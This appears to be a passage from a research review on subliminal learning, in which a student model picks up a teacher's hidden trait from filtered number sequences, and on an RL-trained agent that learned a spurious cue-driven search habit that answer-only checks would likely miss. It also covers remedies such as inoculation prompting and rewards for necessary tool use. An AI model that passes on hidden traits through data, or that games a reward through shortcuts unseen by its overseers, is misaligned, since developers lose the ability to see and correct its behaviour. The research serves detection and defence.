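In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it write sequences of numbers. A program discards anything that is not a correctly formatted list of numbers, and a "student" model trains on the rest. The student may then name cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when the teacher and student had the same or closely matched base models. The effect shows that data can change a model's behaviour through patterns that no reader would notice. It is not a shortcut in the strict sense,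 since the numbers do not contain a cue that predicts a label.

The effect also depends on how the student trains. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights $W_0$ fixed and adds a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Training changes only the matrices $B$ and $A$, while $\alpha$ scales the correction and the rank $r$ limits how complex it can be. When the preference was for wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 1.0% of its answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256, compared with 8.9% before training. The effect disappeared when all the weights could change. The rate at rank 32 also fell to 12.9% without the standard opening instruction that the student had received in training.

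Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to transmit a trait. Their evidence comes from open models with a few billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose fine-tuning method OpenAI does not disclose. Tan and colleagues report early signs that inoculation reduces the effect, but a developer would have to know which trait to name.

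### Agents that choose the wrong tool

An agent can take a shortcut in its actions and still give the right answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning to use web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, which often need a search, and 500 maths problems, which may need Python. In separate runs, they added different cues to all the factual questions, such as a line naming a made-up web index as the source.

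They then tested the agent on maths problems with and without the cue. The table gives results for the web-index cue on school-level word problems:

| Training | Search rate with cue | Search rate without cue | Accuracy with cue | Accuracy without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 90.0% |
| No cue in training questions | 1.5% | 0.1% | 86.8% | 89.2% |
| Cue in factual questions | 40.1% | 0.9% | 83.0% | 84.4% |
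| Cue in factual questions, reward for necessary tool use | 0.2% | 0.2% | 92.8% | 88.8% |

The cue raised the search rate by 39.2 percentage points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4. A developer who checked only the final answers would probably have missed the shortcut.

Adding code-like cues to the maths problems did not produce a similar habit of using Python on factual questions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues think this is because the agent never learned the maths task well. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on maths. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since code-like cues on the factual questions raised the search rate on maths by at most 3.5 points. With only two tasks and one training run per condition, the link between competence and shortcuts is still tentative.

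The effect also depended on how strongly the cue was correlated with factual questions. In tests with another cue, an instruction about the format of the final answer, the search rate on harder maths problems rose by 11.7 points when 80% of the training questions with the cue were factual, but did not rise when 70% were.

The remedy was to reward the choice of tool as well as the answer. A separate language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost half a point for each unnecessary one:

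$$\text{reward} = (1 \text{ if the answer is right, otherwise } 0) - 0.5 \times (\text{unnecessary tool calls})$$

A right answer with two needless searches therefore earned no more than a wrong answer with none. This scoring removed almost all cue-driven searches on maths problems without lowering accuracy. The reported results do not show whether the agent still searched as often when a factual question required it. An overly strict judge could also discourage useful searches.

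### Which remedies need someone to name the cue

The tool-use reward works without anyone naming the cue because the judge has a standard for the right decision. Other remedies need different kinds of help:

| Remedy | What somebody has to supply | Must somebody name the cue or behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Edited preference pairs | Rewritten answers for each feature | Yes |
| Inoculation prompting | A prompt that describes the behaviour | Yes |
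| Inoculation with clean examples | The same prompt and a small set of clean examples | Yes |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | The internal directions to remove | Yes |
| Moving or removing notes in the data | The fields to test, which a program can list | Yes, but a program can suggest candidates |
| Fine-tuning on many misleading cues | Examples of other cues | Not the new cue |
| GRASP | A task that fits its assumptions | No |
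| Reward for necessary tool use | A reliable judge of when a tool is needed | No |
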